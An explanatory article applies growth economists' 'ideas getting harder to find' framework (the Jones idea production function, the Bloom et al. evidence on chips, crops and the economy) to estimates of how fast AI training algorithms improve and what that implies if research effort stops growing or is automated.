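# Are ideas in AI getting harder to find? Research effort and the pace of algorithmic progress

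## What does it mean for ideas to get harder to find?

Growth economists say that ideas are getting harder to find when each further percentage improvement in a technology takes more research than the one before. They try to explain why crop yields, the density of computer chips or the output of whole economies can rise at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared such rates with the research behind them and found that research effort had risen substantially while the improvement per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

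Artificial intelligence is a newer case. Methods for training AI models have improved several-fold a year, while AI companies have multiplied their research staff and computing power. If progress depends on this growth in staff and computing power, it should slow when the growth stops, unless AI systems take over the research.

People usually show this kind of progress on a logarithmic plot, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies a quantity by the same factor. A technology that improves by a constant percentage every year traces a straight line on such a plot. The plot shows results but not the effort behind them, so the line alone isn't enough to predict whether the trend will continue. Ten engineers working for twenty years could have produced the same line as a workforce that began at ten and doubled every two years, ending above ten thousand. If hiring stops, progress continues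 at the same rate in the first case and slows in the second.

### Progress and effort in AI

Telling the two histories apart requires separate measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research. The output measure is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so if the requirement falls to a third, A triples. As a simple illustration, it uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold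 a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of algorithmic progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and the rise in capability achieved with a fixed amount of compute. The first suits a growth model better because it is a simple multiple, so the modeller doesn't have to decide how many points of capability count as "twice as good".

Algorithmic progress is only part of why AI models improve. A company can also train a better model by using more compute with existing methods, so a rising benchmark score is weak evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Researchers combine compute and algorithmic progress in a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes as the compute available for AI development after accounting for better software. It is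 usually calculated as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so four times the compute with methods three times as efficient gives twelve times the effective compute. This formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues use it while citing evidence that the savings have been larger for large models.

Research effort is the total input to research in a given period. It includes human researchers, AI systems working as researchers, and experiment compute, which is the computing power that laboratories use to test research ideas rather than to train the final model or serve users. People and chips have no common unit, so Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. For example, if a laboratory splits its research budget equally between staff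 and experiment compute, and in a year its staff doubles and its experiment compute quadruples, its research effort grows about 2.8-fold. The reasoning is that a laboratory trying to get the most from its money will shift spending toward whatever yields more progress per dollar, until the budget shares match what each input contributes. Laboratories may misjudge this, in which case the shares reflect what they believed each input contributed.

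Research productivity is the percentage improvement obtained per unit of research effort, so growth equals effort times productivity by definition. If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate while effort rises, productivity must be falling. This conclusion requires no theory, but it can't be used to make forecasts because it doesn't explain why productivity is falling or show whether it will keep falling.

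### The idea production function

The usual theory grew out of a failed prediction. In the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, so an economy that doubles its research staff should double its growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Their research workforces had multiplied since the 1950s, and growth had not sped up. Jones proposed a modified version, an idea production function, meaning an equation that gives the rate of improvement from current effort and the level already reached. In the notation common in work on AI, it reads:

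growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of efficiency reached so far and E is current research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the choice of units. The two exponents determine how the pace changes with A and E.

The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder each further gain becomes as A, the level of efficiency, rises. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort yields. With β = 0.5, each doubling reduces the growth rate by about 29 per cent, and with β = 0 the rate does not drop. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two opposing forces whose net effect β captures. Research may resemble a fishing pond, where every fish caught makes the next harder to catch, since people tend to find the most obvious ideas first. Earlier discoveries can also make today's researchers more effective, which Jones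 calls the "standing on shoulders" effect.

A positive β means that ideas get harder to find in percentage terms, but each researcher may still add more to A in absolute terms as A grows. Jones writes the equation for the absolute amount added to A, where the exponent on A is 1 − β. If β = 0.5 and efficiency quadruples, each researcher adds twice as much to A as before, so past discoveries have helped on balance. But A is four times as large, so the percentage improvement per researcher has halved.

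The choice of yardstick is not always obvious. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that for some measures of performance, it is unclear whether A should be the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. The paper recommends using the version for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. Training efficiency is a natural candidate because people already express it as a multiple per year.

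The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much is lost when many people work at once. If λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate at that moment, but if λ = 0.5, it multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4. Jones attributes the loss to duplication, because two teams that run the same experiment produce only one result. Economists also describe this as researchers "stepping on each other's toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found the effect to be fairly strong.

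Dividing the equation by E gives research productivity, θ · A^(−β) · E^(λ−1), which can fall for two reasons. The level of efficiency may have risen, or the field may have become crowded. Only the first means that good ideas are running short, since crowding would ease if the field had fewer researchers. Separating the two effects requires data in which effort and efficiency do not simply rise together, and there is little such data for AI so far.

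### What a steady rate of progress requires

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate, as in the straight line on the logarithmic plot. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Since θ never changes, A^(−β) · E^λ has to stay fixed, which means that E^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If effort grows at rate g_E, then E^λ grows at λ times g_E. If efficiency grows at rate g_A, then A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

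λ · g_E = β · g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. On a logarithmic plot of efficiency and effort over time, r is the slope of the efficiency line divided by the slope of the effort line. Growth rates here are continuous, meaning each is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If efficiency quadruples while effort doubles, r = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

If effort keeps growing at a constant rate, efficiency approaches this path from either side. When A grows faster than r times the growth rate of effort, A^β rises faster than E^λ and efficiency growth slows. When A grows more slowly than that, E^λ rises faster and efficiency growth speeds up. In the long run, the pace of progress therefore depends on how fast effort grows and hardly at all on how large it is. If a laboratory doubled its research effort once and otherwise kept expanding at its old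 rate, its algorithms would improve faster for a while, then gradually return to their old rate of improvement. They would end up 2^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return to research, r, is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Cunningham and colleagues use these figures in a rough calibration for AI, although the figure for effort is partly an assumption because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research spending. Research productivity falls by two thirds every year in this case, even though each proportional increase in effort eventually brings an equal proportional increase in efficiency. If tripling efficiency takes 100 units of effort in the first year, it takes 300 in the second and 900 in the third. After five years, each tripling takes 243 times the original effort.

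Even a high r is compatible with ideas getting harder to find, since any finite positive r requires a positive β. On a steady path, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever r may be. What r determines is how much efficiency the field gets in return:

| Return to research (r) | Yearly growth in efficiency if effort triples yearly | Yearly fall in research productivity | Extra effort needed to keep the same pace after efficiency doubles |
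|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9-fold | two thirds | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 3-fold | two thirds | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | two thirds | 4 times as much |

Romer's model assumes β = 0. The level of A then drops out of the equation, and the growth rate depends on effort alone. A fixed team could keep efficiency tripling every year indefinitely, and a growing team would make growth accelerate. With λ = 1 and effort tripling each year, a 3-fold efficiency gain in the first year would be followed by a 27-fold gain in the second and a nearly 20,000-fold gain in the third. In AI, effort has multiplied, but efficiency has grown at a roughly steady rate instead of accelerating like this.

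That pattern suggests a positive β, but it could also arise if λ were zero, because effort would then have no influence on progress and the two could follow unrelated paths. A λ of zero seems implausible for research as a whole, but it is a real problem for any particular *measure* of research. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of inputs explains the course of progress significantly better than leaving inputs out. A measure that counts the wrong people or omits experiment compute could produce that result even where research effort matters a great deal.

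They also warn against reading too much into an r obtained by dividing one growth rate by another. The division is exact only when both quantities grow exponentially. Otherwise, it still works reasonably well if effort has risen throughout and λ is large, but it can mislead if λ is small. It also gives only the ratio r, not λ and β separately. A field with λ and β both equal to 1 has the same r as a field with both equal to 0.2, but the second would respond far more slowly to a change in the growth of its effort.

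### When effort can no longer multiply

No organisation can triple its research staff every year for long, since a workforce of 1,000 would reach 59 million within a decade. Growth in human effort must eventually slow toward the growth of the population that supplies it, and if β is positive, efficiency growth should slow too. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) makes the corresponding argument about the United States, that growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because education levels and the share of people in research have risen, and so could slow markedly. For AI, the steady-growth relation implies that with r = 1 and effort growing 20 per cent a year, efficiency would eventually grow 20 per cent a year instead of tripling. If effort stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

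The same equation allows a second outcome, because E does not have to consist of people. Jones mentions that AI could eventually augment or even replace human researchers. Effort could then keep multiplying without hiring, as better algorithms let the same chips do more research. In the simplest version of this loop, with research fully automated and the number of chips fixed, progress would accelerate only if r were greater than 1. Epoch AI cautions that this version treats thinking as the only input. If experiments also matter, and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need, the loop is weaker than the simple equation implies.

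## What have economists found by counting researchers?

If research productivity never changed, a fixed team of researchers could keep any technology improving at a fixed percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this against decades of records on computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, hundreds of companies and the whole US economy. Research productivity fell in nearly every case, typically by 3 to 10 per cent a year.

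### Turning budgets into researchers

For most of these cases, the records show how much organisations spent on research, not how many people did it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. A budget of $10 million at an average income of $50,000 counts as 200 researchers. If the budget grows to $40 million while the average income doubles, it counts as 400. Spending on equipment and materials is converted into researchers in the same way.

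Adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead would be misleading. Skilled wages usually rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so a team of constant size costs more each decade even after inflation. Research effort would seem to grow when it hadn't, and research productivity would seem to fall even if a fixed team could sustain steady growth.

Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for differences in talent. A company that hires weaker candidates after running out of excellent ones will usually pay them less, so its spending rises by less than its head count. Bloom and colleagues do not adjust their main results for duplicated work, which amounts to setting the exponent λ to 1. But even halving the growth rate of effort, which they regard as an extreme correction, would only slow the declines.

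### Chips: 18 times the researchers for the same doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year (ln 2 / 2). Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort from the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and find that it rose 18-fold over that period.

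Research effort rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. If effort in 1971 is set to 1, each unit of effort produced 35 percentage points of growth in that year and 35/18, or about 1.9, in 2014. Over 43 years, this is an average fall of ln 18 / 43, or about 6.7 per cent a year (6.8 per cent before rounding). At that rate productivity halves roughly every ten years, so the industry had to double its research about once a decade to keep the same pace. Had productivity stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

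The size of the fall depends on which companies are counted. Weighting each company's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors reduces the fall to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, and much of the growth in its research came from taking over work that other companies had done before. Measuring AI research by the budget of a single successful laboratory would overstate the field's growth in the same way.

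The chip figures also give a value for β. Research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of density, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and the return to research, r, is about 5. Each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. This increase is small, and it compounds to a factor of 18 only because density doubled more than 21 times.

Research productivity has fallen more slowly for the US economy than for chips, but the economy's β is above 3. At that β, if the economy's productivity doubled, it would need roughly ten times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. A rapid fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence that a field is running out of ideas, since it may only reflect a rapid increase in the resources spent on research. Bloom and colleagues think this happened in chips, because so many industries wanted better ones.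 A fall in AI's research productivity could be misread in the same way, because AI research effort has grown far faster than the chip industry's did.

### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues report these rates for a selection of their cases:

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
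| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | does not halve | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not calculated |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | not calculated |
| Company sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
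| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 per cent a year. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold over forty of those years. The increase is only about 5-fold if research on herbicides and pesticides is included, and by this wider count research productivity for cotton rose slightly instead of falling. Yields also depend on weather and on what farmers choose to plant and spray, so they are a noisier measure of ideas than transistor counts.

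For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade. They measured research effort by counting scientific publications, because spending is hard to divide among diseases. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field can apparently get easier to find before they get harder. AI may be young enough to still be in that earlier phase.

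For drugs, the output is the number of new medicines that American regulators approve each year. That number has shown little trend, while research effort rose 9-fold. By 2007, approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11, but a run of good years then reduced the total decline to a factor of 5. Minor and major medicines count equally in this measure.

The company data cover businesses listed on the US stock market and use growth in sales, market value or employment as a proxy for new ideas. Among 469 companies with records across three decades, research effort rose almost 4-fold while research productivity, measured by sales, fell 9-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 per cent of the companies. This is the weakest of the evidence because sales can grow or shrink for many reasons besides invention, and companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature, even if ideas are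 not getting harder to find.

Research productivity across the US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, according to Bloom and colleagues. They looked at the whole economy to test whether opening new fields, as in the move from steam to electricity to semiconductors, could offset diminishing returns within each field. They measured research output by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. That growth slowed by less than a factor of 2, so almost all of the fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort.

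The opposite worry is that research productivity is stable in each field and only appears to fall in the economy-wide figures, because a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products. The chip and crop studies address that possibility, since each follows a single product. They don't rule out that all the additional research went into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new kinds at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a growing population should supply more people for both tasks.

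Böing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the company analysis with three decades of data from Germany and China and found declines in both. A later summary, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Böing and Hünermund, 2023), put the fall at 5.2 per cent a year in Germany and 23.8 per cent in China, so research productivity halved every 13 years in Germany and every 3 years in China. The Chinese figure probably reflects more than a shortage of new ideas. According to a report from the German research institute ZEW, China gains less from catching up with foreign technology as it approaches the frontier. Much Chinese research had consisted of adopting existing knowledge, which runs out faster than new ideas do. An AI laboratory that starts by reproducing its rivals' methods could see a similar drop once it has caught up.

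### Why would research become less productive?

The most familiar explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first, as in Charles Jones's fishing pond analogy. This would also apply to AI algorithms, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who works on it. An AI system searching for a better training method has the same improvements left to find as a person does.

A reviewer on the blog Nintil points out that this explanation doesn't show why problems should get harder faster than tools improve, and admits to having no good answer. A modern particle collider is far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists now also have computers and materials that she lacked. In AI research the tools are themselves AI systems that are improving quickly, so the balance between harder problems and better tools could differ from the one in research on crops or drugs.

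The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) proposed a different mechanism, the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors worked in larger teams and were older when they first patented. Under this explanation, good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but people spend more of their careers preparing to find them, and each person masters a smaller part of the field.

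The burden of knowledge would apply to human AI researchers, though perhaps less than to researchers in older sciences. It should affect AI systems doing research much less, because each human researcher needs decades of education, while a developer can train a model once and run many copies with the same knowledge. The developer still has to pay for the training and give the model new results, but doesn't have to pay for the training again with each additional copy.

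Companies may also waste effort by repeating each other's failures. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) mention a suggestion by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu that drug companies increasingly repeat research that has already failed at rival companies. AI laboratories have the same problem wherever they keep unsuccessful experiments secret. Replacing human researchers with AI systems would not solve it unless the laboratories also shared their results.

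### Does the result depend on the yardstick?

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so they accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper. Measured by absolute gains, chip researchers became more productive, not less. Chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about 3-million-fold. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher still grew more than 160,000-fold.

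Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. Economists prefer percentages because living standards grow that way and because the model they set out to test has constant percentage growth. Nintil's review accepts percentages for chips but notes that some technologies improve linearly, and others faster than exponentially for a time. The objection to percentages has little force for algorithmic efficiency in AI, which is already expressed as a multiple.

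The reviewer also suspected that the chip result reflected Intel getting worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas getting harder to find. Intel spent far more on research than its competitors, but by 2020 its rival AMD had been improving its processors faster on a smaller budget. To test this suspicion, the reviewer dropped the chip designers and kept only TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, and its equipment suppliers. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing this spending by wages gives an 8-fold rise in effort, and adjusting for inflation instead gives nearly the same answer.

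The reviewer concluded that the original result stands. An 8-fold rise in 20 years is over 10 per cent a year, which is steeper than the 18-fold rise in 43 years that Bloom and colleagues found. The 8-fold figure probably overstates the trend, though, because TSMC was expanding into work that other manufacturers had done.

The reviewer could not find any selection of companies that gave constant research productivity, and concluded that the models' assumption of constant productivity might be wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that steady progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the default assumption. If he is right, the data show how science has always worked, not a recent decline. This is a good reason not to blame today's universities or companies for the trend, but it doesn't weaken the forecast that progress will slow when effort stops growing.

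### Are the newer researchers less able?

If the most gifted people enter research first, each expansion of the field brings in people with less aptitude. Output per researcher then falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modelled this career choice and fitted the model to earnings data. They conclude that the average ability of researchers has dropped substantially, and that this explains a considerable part of the fall in research productivity.

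They describe this part of the decline as transitional. Average ability falls while research takes up a growing share of the workforce, and that share can't grow forever. Once the share levels off, this part of the decline should end. The true β would then be lower than the historical trend implies, and long-run growth for a given growth in effort would be higher.

Bloom and colleagues reply that their method already corrects for talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. The correction works only if pay follows ability, which, according to Nintil's review, is doubtful in universities but more plausible in the chip industry. The correction also may not have changed the economy-wide figures much. In Bloom and colleagues' appendix, research effort calculated from spending grew about as fast as the plain number of American researchers. If the newcomers had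 been much less able and much worse paid, the spending-based measure should have grown more slowly, unless equipment and other costs made up the difference.

The average ability of college graduates may also have fallen as more people attend college. Their average income would then understate how fast pay has risen for someone of constant ability, and measured research effort would grow too quickly. As a rough correction, adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth reduces the decline in research productivity from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent a year for chips, and from about 5 to about 4 per cent for the economy. Lower ability could account for part of the decline, but a far larger correction would be needed to eliminate it.

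AI laboratories that multiply their staff within a few years could easily lower the average ability of their researchers. This would not happen if the additional researchers were copies of one AI model, since all the copies would be equally capable. Duplicated work might increase, though, because identical copies may be more inclined to try the same things.

### What if the inventions arrive but growth does not?

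All these calculations for the wider economy rest on the unstated assumption that growth measures ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, asked separately whether research still produces inventions and whether inventions still produce growth. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records on American businesses from 1977 to 2021. The data show the usual divergence, with research spending up threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat.

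The first link seems to have held up. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents. A 10 per cent increase in a company's research spending came with about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. The response of patents to spending is also flat or rising if one counts only breakthrough patents, or weights patents by how often later ones cite them.

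The second link did not weaken. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker, while growth from other sources slowed. Fort and colleagues list market structure and regulation among the possible causes, and consider that companies may benefit less from one another's inventions than they used to. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

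Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret and the patent office's standards change. Fort and colleagues also caution that their estimates do not prove that extra research caused the extra patents. They adjust for consumer prices, which rose more slowly than wages. This makes research effort grow faster than it would if they adjusted for wages, which works against their conclusion.

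More importantly, patents per dollar can rise even while ideas get harder to find in the percentage sense. Fort and colleagues count the absolute number of new patents per dollar, which for any β between 0 and 1 rises with the stock of ideas even as percentage growth gets harder. The steady link between patents and company growth is also a link between percentages, so the same percentage increase in sales takes more patents as the stock grows. The patent evidence therefore counts against a very steep decline but not a moderate one.

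Obstacles between invention and growth, such as weak competition or slow adoption, can't explain the chip result either, because transistors per chip are a physical count that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds a profitable use for them. The same is true of algorithmic efficiency in AI, since a better algorithm needs less compute even if it doesn't raise anyone's income. Because AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret, counting patents would be a poor way to repeat the study for AI.

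The objection is stronger when applied to AI's effect on the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, points out that if low output per researcher is the main constraint on growth, the remedy is to add researchers, and AI could supply many. If the constraint comes after the invention, adding AI researchers would raise growth less.

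Fort and colleagues also point out that the equation can match any history if economists may choose a new β for each field and period, a criticism that applies directly to AI. Among the cases above, β runs from −0.9 for one measure of cotton to 7.2 for one measure of corn. Nearly all the values are positive, so it is reasonable to expect diminishing returns in AI algorithms too. But the range is far too wide to give a β for AI, which has to be estimated from AI's own record of progress and effort.

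## How fast do AI algorithms improve?

Most estimates put algorithmic progress between 1.6-fold and 10-fold a year, and a few are much higher. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to about 10-fold and the higher one to 100,000-fold. Some of the spread is noise, but researchers have also studied different stages of training and different sizes of model, and some track the typical model while others track the most efficient one.

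### Two ways to measure it

The more common method treats algorithmic progress as a remainder. Researchers collect the scores, training compute and release dates of many published models. They estimate how much of the improvement extra compute alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to better methods and data.

Suppose that, with the same methods, ten times the training compute raises a model's benchmark score by 10 points. Over one year, companies quadruple their training compute and the best score rises by 11 points. On a logarithmic scale, quadrupling is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase, so the extra compute accounts for about 6 of the 11 points. Gaining the other 5 or so with the old methods would have required multiplying compute by a further 3.2 or so (10^(5/10)). Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew about 3.2-fold that year.

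The result depends heavily on how much compute is assumed to help. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 points, compute accounts for 4.8 of the 11 points, and the remaining 6.2 are equivalent to about 6 times as much compute (10^(6.2/8)). The estimate therefore nearly doubles with a modest change in the assumption. Such errors are hard to rule out because companies tend to adopt better methods and more compute at the same time.

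A simpler method doesn't use a statistical model. Researchers pick a score, find the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and points out that very few models determine each line. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a 5-fold gain per month, or 244 million-fold per year.

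The second method uses experiments. Researchers train models with old and new algorithms and compare the compute that each needs to reach the same score. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Retraining avoids having to estimate how much compute contributes to performance, but it is expensive, so most such experiments use small models. OpenAI also cautioned that the method doesn't capture progress when a capability first appears. If older algorithms could not have reached a score with any feasible amount of compute, there is no meaningful ratio between old and new.

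### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The study starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. It then adds a term for time, so that the equation predicts a lower error in later years for the same size and amount of text.

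In Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, often rounded to 3. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and a later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Extended over the nine years to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of that number because they never observed a gain even half as large in their data.

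Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the same kind of subtraction using the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Because this measures practical work, their estimate also includes gains from post-training, the later stages that refine a model for particular tasks. To estimate the effect of compute, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained several sizes with the same methods. Ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. Actual time horizons grew much faster than the growth in compute would explain at that rate, and the difference amounts to algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year. The interval is again very wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, and the estimated effect of compute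 is based on only two model families.

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he gave a best guess of about 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He based this judgement on a survey of published estimates, several of which exceed 3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, arrived at 6-fold with its main method and 20-fold with an alternative. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, drew lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold to 60-fold.

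The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but only part of that fall counts as algorithmic progress. According to METR (2026), the research organisation that developed the time-horizon measure, the figure comes from an analysis by Parker Whitfill that holds the hardware fixed, so it excludes gains from better chips. It still includes gains from programmers making the same chips work faster, for instance by using less precise arithmetic, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Algorithmic progress is only the reduction in operations, which METR reports as about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 27-fold to 41-fold over the seven years.

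The fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2 suggests a similar rate. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training a slightly better model now costs about $73, a 600-fold reduction. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that the price of a computing operation fell about 10-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold reduction by 10 leaves a 60-fold reduction, or about 1.8-fold a year, from everything other than cheaper hardware.

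| Source | What it compares | Stage of training | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Operations needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 1.6 to 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | All stages | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from published estimates | All stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
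| MIRI | Least compute for a given capability, 2023–2025 | All stages | 16 to 60-fold |

Contests to beat a training record can overstate how fast new ideas arrive, because competitors also catch up by using existing techniques. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5-fold a year. METR reviewed the 77 records and attributed a 6.7-fold gain to techniques taken directly from published work, 3-fold to adaptations of existing work, and only 1.6-fold to ideas that originated in the contest.

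### The typical model and the most efficient one

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked whether leading companies owe their results to private techniques or to compute. They analyzed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide the differences in score among training compute, release period, developer and factors specific to each model.

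The effect of the release period represents progress shared across developers. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, this progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is a factor of about 3.5 a year, the same rate that Whitfill and colleagues found.

Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft was about 61 times as efficient as the small developers that served as the baseline, and the Chinese company DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from training small models on text written by larger ones. If so, the figure overstates Microsoft's efficiency, because the small models' training compute leaves out the compute used for the larger ones. Efficiency varied almost as much within companies, with a developer's 90th-percentile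 model 41 times as efficient as its 10th-percentile model.

This variation explains much of the disagreement in the table. Looking for the least compute that has ever reached a given score selects the best model from the most efficient developer each time. When Mertens and colleagues did this for a fairly low MMLU-Pro score, the minimum fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Those declines are about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, while the same data give 3.5-fold a year for shared progress. MIRI's estimate, which uses a similar method, is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company could match today's best model, but much less useful for measuring how fast the methods behind the best model improve.

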